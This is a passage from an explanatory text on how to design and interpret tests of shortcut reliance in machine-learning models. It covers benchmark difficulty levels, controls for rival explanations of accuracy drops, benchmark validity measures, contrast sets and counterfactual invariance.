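A benchmark can include several levels of difficulty so that weak models don't score at the floor on every level, or strong models at the ceiling. Spawrious has easy, medium and hard levels for each of its two versions. The table shows the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, and a larger one, ResNet-50, after standard training.

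| Network | Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | One-to-one | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Many-to-many | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

Within each version, the training correlation is equally strong at every level, and only the pairing of breeds with backgrounds changes. Lynch and colleagues tried random pairings and sorted them into levels by how badly standard training did. They don't explain why some pairings are harder.

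A level chosen this way may not be hard for another network. ResNet-50 scored almost 6 points higher on the hard many-to-many level than on the medium one. The type of shift can also vary between levels. In the medium one-to-one test, corgis appear in snow, a background no breed had in training, so for corgis the test introduces a new background instead of reversing a correlation.

In Colored MNIST the designer controls how often colour agrees with the label, and Salaudeen and Koyejo used this to test how the choice of training data affects difficulty. They kept the inverted test set, in which colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, and added a third training set to the usual two. Colour agreed with the label in 70% of the added images in one experiment and 20% in the other, so in the second experiment the added set was also reversed. They used test images to choose the settings for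 every method.

| Colour agreement in the training sets | Average | Standard training | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 51.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 16.3% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 52.6% | 71.4% | 51.7% |

When training included the reversed set, group DRO came within 4 points of 75%, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. Standard training also improved greatly but was still 22 points short. IRM stayed close to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

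The averages explain most of this. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor when it agrees with the label in 85% or 80% of the training images, and the worse one at 63%. Adding the reversed set therefore makes shape more useful than colour for reducing error in standard training, but adding the 70% set does not.

The severity of a shift therefore depends on the range of the training data as well as on the test set. All three rows of the table use the same test set, with 10% agreement. That is 70 points below the nearest training set in the first row, 60 in the second and 10 in the last. Salaudeen and Koyejo cite theory suggesting that standard training is already the safest method when the test distribution is a mixture of the training distributions. A benchmark with many varied training sets can easily meet this condition, even when its test set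 looks very different from each of them.

### How many conflicting examples to include

The mixture also determines how precisely a test measures reliance. Suppose a designer can afford 1,000 test items, and the model has accuracies of *A* = 0.95 on aligned items and *C* = 0.60 on conflicting ones. With *n* aligned items and *m* conflicting ones, the standard error of the reliance gap is

√( *A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + *C*(1 − *C*)/*m* ).

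| Share of items that conflict | Aligned items | Conflicting items | Standard error | 95% interval for the 35-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 50 | 0.070 | 21 to 49 points |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0.024 | 30 to 40 points |
| 95% | 50 | 950 | 0.035 | 28 to 42 points |

An in-distribution test with 5% conflicting items would need about 8,400 items to match the precision of the balanced test. The inverted test is more precise than the in-distribution test because accuracy on the conflicting items, near 60%, varies more from sample to sample than accuracy on the other items, near 95%, so more of the test should be conflicting items. The ideal share of conflicting items for these accuracies is 69%, but it lowers the standard error only from the balanced test's 0.024 to 0.022, and a designer doesn't know the accuracies in advance.

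A balanced test is therefore the best default for measuring reliance on a known shortcut, as long as the designer reports scores on aligned and conflicting examples separately. Recent work still uses this design. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes training sets with correlations of 98% to 100% between label and shortcut, and test sets of 1,000 images balanced over both.

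An inverted test is better when accuracy on the conflicting cases matters most, as it does for untreated collapsed lungs. With 95% of the items conflicting, the standard error of *C* is 0.016, compared with 0.022 for the balanced test. Evaluators still need some aligned examples, in the same test or a separate one, to tell whether the model can do the task at all.

A fixed model's scores on different mixtures lie on a straight line, so a graded test is mainly useful when its steps change something other than the mixture, such as the strength of the training correlation or how conspicuous the shortcut is. It is also useful for methods that adapt to the test data, because their scores do not follow a line. The designer should set the value of each step in advance, so that a level doesn't count as hard only because one network did badly on it.

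## When accuracy falls, is the shortcut to blame or a harder test?

If a model does worse on a test that breaks a correlation, it may have relied on the shortcut. But breaking the correlation usually changes the examples in other ways too, and any of these changes can lower accuracy. The table lists four other explanations for the drop and an experiment to test each.

| Rival explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
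|---|---|---|
| The model has never seen inputs like these | Break the correlation using only backgrounds or objects from the training data | Accuracy recovers |
| The task is harder on the new examples | Train another model on data like the test set, or on data without the shortcut | The other model also does badly |
| The training data lacked a kind of example that the model could easily have learned | Train the model a little further on a few examples like those in the test | Accuracy recovers quickly |
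| The result is due to chance in training | Train the same model several times | The drop varies greatly between runs |

Several explanations can be true at once, so researchers often have to work out how much of the drop each one accounts for.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A model may fail to recognize a cow in a photograph taken on a beach because it relied on grass to identify cows, or just because it has never seen a beach. In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) separated these two causes by giving the same networks two different tests.

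Each image showed a handwritten digit as a black silhouette on a small photograph. In the training data, each of the ten digits had its own set of background photographs, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone. The first test used the same photographs but shuffled the sets among the digits, so 3s might appear on backgrounds previously used for 7s. The second test used photographs that were not in the training data.

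With four backgrounds per digit, a small network scored 37.5% on the shuffled backgrounds and 45.7% on the unseen ones. If unfamiliar backgrounds had been the main problem, the network should have scored lower on the unseen ones. A control network that saw only the digits scored about 94%, so the digits were easy enough to read.

A remedy can also look much better on one test than on the other. When Hidayat averaged the predictions of eight networks, accuracy rose by 21.9 points on the unseen backgrounds but by only 4.6 points on the shuffled ones. A researcher who had run only the unseen-background test might have concluded that averaging largely solves the problem.

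More backgrounds per digit make the shortcut harder to memorise. With eight backgrounds, a single network scored 71.3% on the shuffled test and the average of eight networks scored 88.4%. With 32 or more, a single network scored above 91%. A larger network scored only 13.0% with eight backgrounds, probably because it could memorise more of them.

Another advantage of the shuffled test is that every background points to a particular digit, so Hidayat could count how often a network named that digit. With eight backgrounds, this happened in 26.9% of images for a single network and 16.3% for the average of eight networks.

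Those rates need a baseline because some test images kept a background from the correct digit's set. For the eight networks, the accuracy and the follow rate add up to 104.7%, so this must be true of at least 4.7% of the images. Randomly shuffling ten background sets among the digits leaves one set with its original digit on average. If that happened here, even a network that ignored the background would have a follow rate of about 10%, and averaging removed more than half of the follow rate above that level.

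The thesis covers only one artificial dataset with a perfect training correlation, and its results depend on how the networks were trained. Switching the error measure minimised in training to cross-entropy, another common choice, lowered a single network's score on the shuffled test by 33 points.

Which wrong task a robot performs can also help show whether a shortcut is to blame. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on two groups of tasks, one seen only from the left and the other only from the right. They then swapped the camera views. The robot never completed the task it was told to do, and it scored 0.73 on a 0-to-1 measure of how often it carried out the tasks that used to go with that view. Confusion about the new angle could explain why it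 failed the assigned task, but not why it so often did the other group's tasks.

Editing can make images unfamiliar too, since cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere leaves odd edges. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) controlled for this with two sets of pasted pictures. In one, the new background came from another image of the same class, such as a different picture of a dog. In the other, it came from a class chosen at random. Both sets have pasting artefacts, but only the first has backgrounds that carry information about the label. The table shows the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, after training on two datasets.

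| Training data | Original pictures | Pasted, background from same class | Pasted, background from random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only the nine broad classes in the test | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Both networks lost about 20 points between the first column and the last. The ImageNet network had lost 14 of those points by the middle column, where the background still suited the object, so most of its loss probably came from the editing. The other network lost 6 points to the editing and 14 to the random backgrounds. Without the middle column, the two networks would seem to rely on backgrounds equally.

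### A harder task

Some test sets are harder for any model. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced the suite of natural shifts, gives the example of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. A model trained on European fields may do worse on North American ones partly because the wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart.

Comparing the model's scores on European and North American fields cannot separate the effect of density from the effect of the shift. The paper recommends training a second model on North American fields and testing both models on the same North American images. If the second model also does badly, the images are hard. The difference between the two models' scores is then a better estimate of the harm done by the shift. But this method requires many labelled examples from the new setting, which researchers often don't have.

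When researchers know what the shortcut is, they can use a control that has no access to it, such as the greyscale network for Colored MNIST. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, standard training with 500 images fell 31 points short of a perfect score. The greyscale control fell 18 points short, so colour explains only 13 of the 31 points.

Neither control helps much if the shortcut is unknown and new training data are scarce. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) instead measured how uncertain a group of ten networks was about each image. They averaged the networks' predicted probabilities for each class and calculated the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. They then averaged the entropy over training to get a "confusion score", which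 requires no labels for the test images.

The mean confusion score was 0.36 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, where accuracy was 83%, and 0.64 on CINIC-10, a related collection, where accuracy was 57%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images with high scores, such as planes without visible wings or tails. But when the networks misclassified images with low scores, they gave the same wrong answer, such as calling a plane over the sea a ship.

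When models confidently agree on a wrong answer, it suggests that they share a shortcut, but an incorrect label in the test set would produce the same pattern. A high confusion score does not rule out shortcuts either. Şimşek and colleagues point out that several classes in the training data appear on a white background, so a network that relies on the background may not clearly favor any one of them.

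### A gap in the training data

A model may also fail because it was never trained on a certain kind of example, even though it could learn to handle that kind from a few. To check this, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed taking a model that does badly on a special test, training it further on a small number of examples of the same kind, and scoring it again on both the ordinary test and the special one. There are three main outcomes.

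| Ordinary test | Special test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy rises to nearly the ordinary level | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy stays low | The model has trouble learning what the test requires |
| Accuracy falls | Any result | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has a shortcut of its own |

Liu and colleagues tried this on several tests made by altering MNLI examples. One test added the words "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and another "and false is not true". Both additions lowered accuracy, though neither changes the correct answer. After 100 extra training examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set, a model called ESIM had closed more than 90% of the gap on both tests and did about as well as before on ordinary examples.

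Misspelled words had the second outcome. Extra training barely helped, even for a version of ESIM that could read the individual letters.

A test of numerical reasoning had the third outcome. After training on 100 examples from the test, ESIM did as well on it as it had originally done on MNLI, but it became much worse at MNLI. The model had probably learned a shortcut in the test, since it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on the test. The phrases "more than" and "less than" appeared in 35% of the hypotheses, and 95% of those hypotheses were labeled "neutral".

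Something similar happened with Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. After training on 400 of these altered examples, one model closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on ordinary and altered passages, but its score on ordinary passages fell by 7%. The model could have improved just by learning to ignore the last sentence.

The first outcome does not rule out that the original model used a shortcut. Models often rely on shortcuts because their training data have too few counterexamples, so a gap in the data can cause the reliance. A quick recovery shows that the fault is easy to correct, unless the model has merely learned to ignore "and true is true". Testing it on examples that break the same correlation in another form would show whether it has. The HANS experiments used a similar check, with some templates left out of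 the extra training data.

The method also needs reasonably balanced labels. In one of the MNLI tests, every correct answer was "contradiction", so a model could get a perfect score by learning to give that answer every time.

Later studies found the same trade-off. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned a table-reasoning model on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model improved on other altered examples but got worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses such examples to improve question-answering models rather than diagnose them, so overfitting to the quirks of the special test is a more serious problem.

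### Differences between training runs

Neural networks start from random weights and see their training examples in random order. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much this randomness affects accuracy by training BERT on MNLI 100 times. Only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples differed between runs. The table shows the networks' accuracy on MNLI and on the HANS examples where each heuristic gives the wrong answer.

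| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS, lexical overlap wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| HANS, subsequence wrong | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| HANS, constituent wrong | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

On MNLI, pairs of the networks agreed on 93% of the examples on average. But on HANS sentences that swap subject and object, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

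Chance can affect the size of the drop, but it cannot explain why every network had one. None of the 100 networks scored below 93% on the examples where the lexical overlap heuristic works or above 55% on the examples where it fails, so every network had a reliance gap of at least 38 points. BERT's 16% in the original HANS study was one standard deviation below the mean of these 100 runs, so a typical run would have scored somewhat higher.

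A larger test set would not help. HANS has 5,000 conflicting examples for lexical overlap, so the random error from the choice of examples is about 0.6 points, a twentieth of the standard deviation between runs. Two runs of the same training method would typically differ by more than 10 points. Estimating the difference between two methods to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 11 runs of each.

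*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats repeated runs with different random seeds as a control condition, because they show how much a score varies when only the seed changes. In that project, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test examples.

A developer who plans to deploy a particular network still needs that network's score. But the score is weak evidence of how another network would behave after the same training, so the developer may need to repeat all the tests on a new version.

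Even an average over many runs can mislead. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted both a rule based on grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On the test, a model that follows the grammar rule scores 100%, and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. Across 80 runs, models with three layers clustered around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore come from models that all apply the rules inconsistently or from a mixture of models that have each settled on one rule, and only the individual scores show which.

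BERT may be closer to the second case. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work that sorted the 100 networks into those that used grammar with some success and those that treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words.

Accuracy on a shifted test can also depend on when training stops. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that some models' accuracy on the shifted test rose and fell during training while their in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. A developer tracking only in-distribution accuracy would not see these swings.

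### Checking the benchmark itself

These controls test a particular result, but there is a broader problem: a benchmark may have the right kind of correlation in its data but be hard for another reason. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) starts from the observation that different training methods work best on different popular benchmarks.

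One comparison covered published results for 22 methods on several benchmarks, including Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and water. Methods with higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds tended to have lower worst-group accuracy on NICO++, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores on each of these two benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the rankings did not differ because scores on one benchmark were too close together to rank.

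Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. *ERM failure.* Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
2. *Discriminative power.* Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. *Convergent validity.* A benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as benchmarks that pose a similar problem, and differently from those that pose another.

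The third requirement needs a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. For this they train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. They then calculate

*K* = log [ *P*(*Y* | *X*, reweighted model) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, standard model) ],

where *X* and *Y* are the inputs and correct labels in the worst test group. If the standard model gives the correct label of an image a probability of 20% and the reweighted model gives it 60%, *K* for that image is log 3, or about 1.1. A high *K* means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot in the worst group, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. If *K* is near zero, discouraging it makes little difference, and if *K* is negative, it does harm.

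An older measure, mutual information, captures only how strongly the shortcut and the label go together in the data. It would stay the same if someone replaced every background in the Waterbirds pictures with noise but kept the labels for land and water. *K*, by contrast, depends on what a network can learn from the pictures.

To check that *K* behaves as it should, Bell and colleagues altered existing datasets.

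| Change | Effect on *K* |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the correlation in Waterbirds or in the celebrity photographs | Rises |
| Add noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, or make them plain grey | Falls |
| Add noise to the backgrounds when they have no correlation with the birds | No such fall |
| Add noise to the birds | Rises |
| Put random errors in the background labels | *K* becomes less able to detect the shortcut |

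They also built two new datasets. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its *K* was the same as that of Waterbirds, 1.32. Animals vs. Plants uses pictures from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the supposed shortcut. Networks can hardly identify the continent from a picture, and *K* was only 0.22. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97 across all the datasets.

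The next table gives the results for ten benchmarks. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in *K* grows, so a higher number is better.

| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
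| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

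ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. It consists of the unedited pictures from Xiao and colleagues and has no background labels, so its "groups" are the nine classes. The same pictures were informative when Xiao's team changed the backgrounds.

Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI meet the first two requirements but not the third. In Animals vs. Plants, accuracy varied by 6.5 points across groups even though the networks could hardly use the continent. Some groups were presumably harder, so low accuracy in one group is by itself weak evidence of a shortcut.

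### Why Waterbirds and NICO++ disagree

*K* was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. On Waterbirds, a network that learns to rely less on the background does much better in the worst group, so methods that reduce this reliance rank highest. On NICO++, the reweighted network did worse in the worst group than the standard one, so the setting is unlikely to be the main source of difficulty, and methods designed to suppress it can help little there. The best method still reached only 37.8% accuracy in the worst group of NICO++.

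A negative *K* does not show what the real difficulty is. It could also mean that reweighting was a poor way to train on this dataset. Bell and colleagues left NICO++ out of one of their checks because some settings made training unstable.

*K* has other limits. It requires accurate labels for the shortcut, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Its value also depends on the network, and values for image models and language models are not comparable. This weakens the conclusion about MultiNLI, because nearly all the other benchmarks in the comparison consist of images. The standard deviations are sensitive to outliers, and a benchmark could fail the second requirement simply because every existing method does equally badly on it. There is also no sharp line between passing and failing. Animals vs. Plants passes the second requirement with a spread of 3.0 points, while ImageNetBG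 fails it with 2.2.

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its *K*, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this procedure by treating eight datasets in turn as the new one. In five cases, it chose a better method than averaging over all the valid benchmarks did. But it did much worse on MetaShift, where its worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, against 80.0% for averaging, and this one failure left it half a point behind on average across the eight datasets.

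Their simpler advice, to leave the invalid benchmarks out of the average, has better support. Doing so led to a better choice of method on six of nine datasets, with a mean gain of 0.7 points.

One of the nine was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image classifiers do worse on pictures from outside the West. *K* is low for Dollar Street, which suggests that this gap may not come from using Western surroundings as a shortcut. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed to remove shortcuts are the right way to close it.

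## Do counterfactual pairs measure invariance better?

Counterfactual pairs measure invariance better as long as the two inputs in each pair differ only in the feature being tested. Each pair then shows whether that feature affects the model's answer to a particular example, even when opposite effects across examples cancel out in the average. However, someone has to make the second input, and when a pair gives a bad result, it can be hard to tell whether the edit or the model is at fault.

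Suppose a test has four pictures of waterbirds: a gull and a duck, each on water and on land. The table gives the answers of two invented models.

| Picture | Group | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on water | aligned | waterbird | waterbird |
| Gull on land | conflicting | landbird | waterbird |
| Duck on water | aligned | landbird | landbird |
| Duck on land | conflicting | waterbird | landbird |

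Both models get half of the aligned pictures and half of the conflicting ones right, so both have a reliance gap of zero. But changing the background changes both of Model 1's answers and neither of Model 2's. Model 2 is invariant to the background but bad at recognizing ducks.

Let *a* be the share of items that a model gets right only on the aligned background, and *b* the share it gets right only on the conflicting one. The reliance gap is *a* − *b*. With two labels, the share of answers that change is *a* + *b*, which can be much larger. That share can't exceed 2 − *A* − *C*, where *A* and *C* are the model's accuracies on the aligned and conflicting backgrounds, so high accuracy limits how far the two measures can differ. If both accuracies are 95%, at most 10% of answers can change, but if both are 78%, as many as 44% can. Pairs therefore add the most information about models of moderate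 accuracy.

The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test, and a good evaluation needs both. An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant, such as the background, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that alters the correct label, such as replacing the gull with a sparrow on the same background, and checks whether the answer changes too.

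| Classifier | Answers that change with the background | Pairs with both answers right when only the bird changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "waterbird" | 0% | 0% |
| Background only | 100% | 0% |
| Bird only, perfect | 0% | 100% |

The classifier that always answers "waterbird" passes every invariance test but fails the sensitivity test. The background classifier also fails the sensitivity test, because it gets exactly one picture in each pair right.

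### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents sensitivity tests for ten language datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, often its creators, made small edits to its test examples, usually changing the correct answer. In one dataset, a model decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. A true sentence about two chow dogs becomes false if "two" is changed to "three" or "chow dogs" to "cats".

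The edits are small so that any telltale wording in the original stays in place while the label changes. Wording that pointed to the correct label before the edit now points to a wrong one, so an aligned example becomes a conflicting one. The researchers edited without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the edits might have targeted that model's particular faults.

A *contrast set* is the group of edited versions of one example. *Contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. The table shows results for six of the datasets, each with a model that was at or near the best of its time.

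| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does a statement support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Is a sentence about two photographs true? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
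| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency cannot be compared across datasets because their sets differ in size. An IMDb set has one edited review, while a BoolQ set has almost five edited questions, so the model has more chances to fail on it.

Consistency also needs a baseline. If a model's errors on the original and edited reviews were unrelated, it would get both reviews right in about 79% of the IMDb pairs (0.938 × 0.842). The actual figure is 77.8%, so it adds little information beyond the two accuracies.

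In UD English, the model must decide, for instance, whether "with" attaches to "ate" or "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". If its errors on the two sentences were unrelated, consistency would be about 30%, but the model scored 17.3%. It tended to make the same choice in both sentences of a pair, so it got one right and the other wrong. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that the model has a fixed preference for one of the two words and largely ignores the rest of the phrase.

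To check whether the edited examples were just harder, researchers who had not written the edits took the tests themselves on four datasets. Their scores fell on the edited examples by 0.4 points for IMDb, 1.2 for PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 for a third dataset and 6.8 for Quoref, which asks who or what a passage refers to. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15.1 points, so greater difficulty could account for almost half of that drop.

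Most edits took one to three minutes, so a researcher could produce 1,000 in about a week. But these are only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues say a contrast set can reveal a fault in a model but cannot confirm that the model has none.

### Revised reviews and narrow edits

Edited examples can also serve as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 film reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network on the original and rewritten reviews.

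| Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Rewriting reverses every label but leaves much of the text alone, so any feature the workers did not change now goes with the opposite label. If most of the original reviews of horror films were negative, most of the revised ones are positive. The revised reviews are therefore an inverted test set for all the unchanged features. Combining the two sets balances those features across the labels, and Kaushik and colleagues found that a film's genre no longer predicted the verdict in the combined data.

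BERT did better on the revised reviews than the small network, but its score on natural language inference fell by more than 30 points when workers had rewritten the premise.

Balancing out every untouched feature causes trouble when the model should use some of those features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the premise, but no longer does if "eating" becomes "drinking". A model that trains only on pairs like this can learn to rely on verbs and ignore numbers. It will then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

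They also prove a version of this for a linear model with equally strong intended and shortcut features. The edits change only some of the intended features. If these make up less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the intended features' total squared strength, training on the edited pairs leaves the model further from the ideal one than training without them.

The effect also appeared when Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 natural language inference examples. These were either ordinary examples or pairs in which workers had only inserted words. Compared with the ordinary examples, the pairs raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy on edits that changed a negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. With the amount of data fixed, including more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI.

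Narrow edits do not always do harm. On BoolQ, training with single-word replacements also improved accuracy on several other types of edit.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples were no more useful for training than the same number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust. It still recommends edited examples for evaluation. More varied edits may make better training data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites were more useful for training than people's minimal edits.

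A test with few types of edit has the same weakness that HANS has when a model has trained on its templates. One person's edits are also only a small sample of the possible ones. When Kaushik and colleagues gave two workers the same review to edit, the places the workers changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average.

### The formal definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that an invariance test looks for. Let *Z* be the feature that should not matter, and let *X*(*z*) be the input as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z* and everything else were the same. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if

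*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′, except perhaps in cases with a total probability of zero. The condition applies to each example separately, so a model can't satisfy it on average.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each example, so Veitch and colleagues derived consequences of invariance that such data can test. These depend on what causes what. A film critic's opinion shapes the text of the review, so the label (the star rating) comes first. In that case, an invariant model's answers must be independent of *Z* among examples with the same label:

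*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*.

When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text influences the label. A common cause, such as the type of product, may also link *Z* to the label. For example, book reviews may tend to be both more positive and more helpful. If data selection does not add another link, an invariant model's answers must be independent of *Z* overall.

Testing the first condition means comparing the cells of the grid within each label. Model 1 in the bird example satisfies the condition perfectly on the four pictures, because it predicts "waterbird" for half of the birds on either background, yet all its predictions depend on the background. A model that fails such a test is not invariant, provided the causal assumptions are right, but a model that passes may not be invariant either. Counterfactual pairs test the definition of invariance directly, though only for the examples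 and edits in the test.

Training a model to satisfy the condition can still bring it closer to invariance. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues altered "the" and "a" in product reviews (for example, "the" became "thexxxxx") so that these words helped to predict the rating. They penalised the model during training for violating one of the two conditions. When that condition matched the causes in the data, swapping the words changed as few as 1.4% of the model's answers, compared with 2.8% at best under the other condition. On one set of real reviews, the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

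Invariance can also make a model less accurate. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm can't use the extra detail that comes from it, even if doing so would improve its predictions everywhere.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

The definition leaves the choice of *Z* to the designer. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that the words that predict the label are not the same set as the words a model should ignore, so a predictive word is not necessarily a shortcut.

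Suppose reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive verdict, but a model should ignore the dish because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was great" leaves the verdict unchanged.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose these four sentences are equally common in a dataset:

| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | positive |
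| The pizza was disappointing. | negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious. | negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing. | positive |

The words "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But replacing "was" with "wasn't", or "delicious" with "disappointing", always reverses the sentiment, so the model needs both the verb and the adjective. Eisenstein concludes that defining a shortcut requires knowledge of the task.

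*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks, the label often depends on the features that researchers call spurious. In MNLI, for example, adding "not" to a hypothesis usually changes whether it follows from the premise, so that edit can't be used to test invariance. Researchers can still test sensitivity by keeping the negation and changing other words until the hypothesis no longer contradicts the premise.

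### When a generator makes the edits

X-rays are harder to edit by hand than sentences. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator called RadCF to change the view from which an X-ray was taken. The beam can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and patients too ill to stand are more likely to get the front-to-back view. A classifier could therefore use the view as a shortcut for disease.

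The researchers built ten training sets from the NIH chest X-rays, with increasingly strong links between the view and fluid around the lungs. In the least biased set, 10% of front-to-back images and 18% of back-to-front images showed fluid. In the most biased set, the figures were 0.6% and 81%. They trained classifiers on each set to detect fluid, then counted how often their answers changed when RadCF switched the view.

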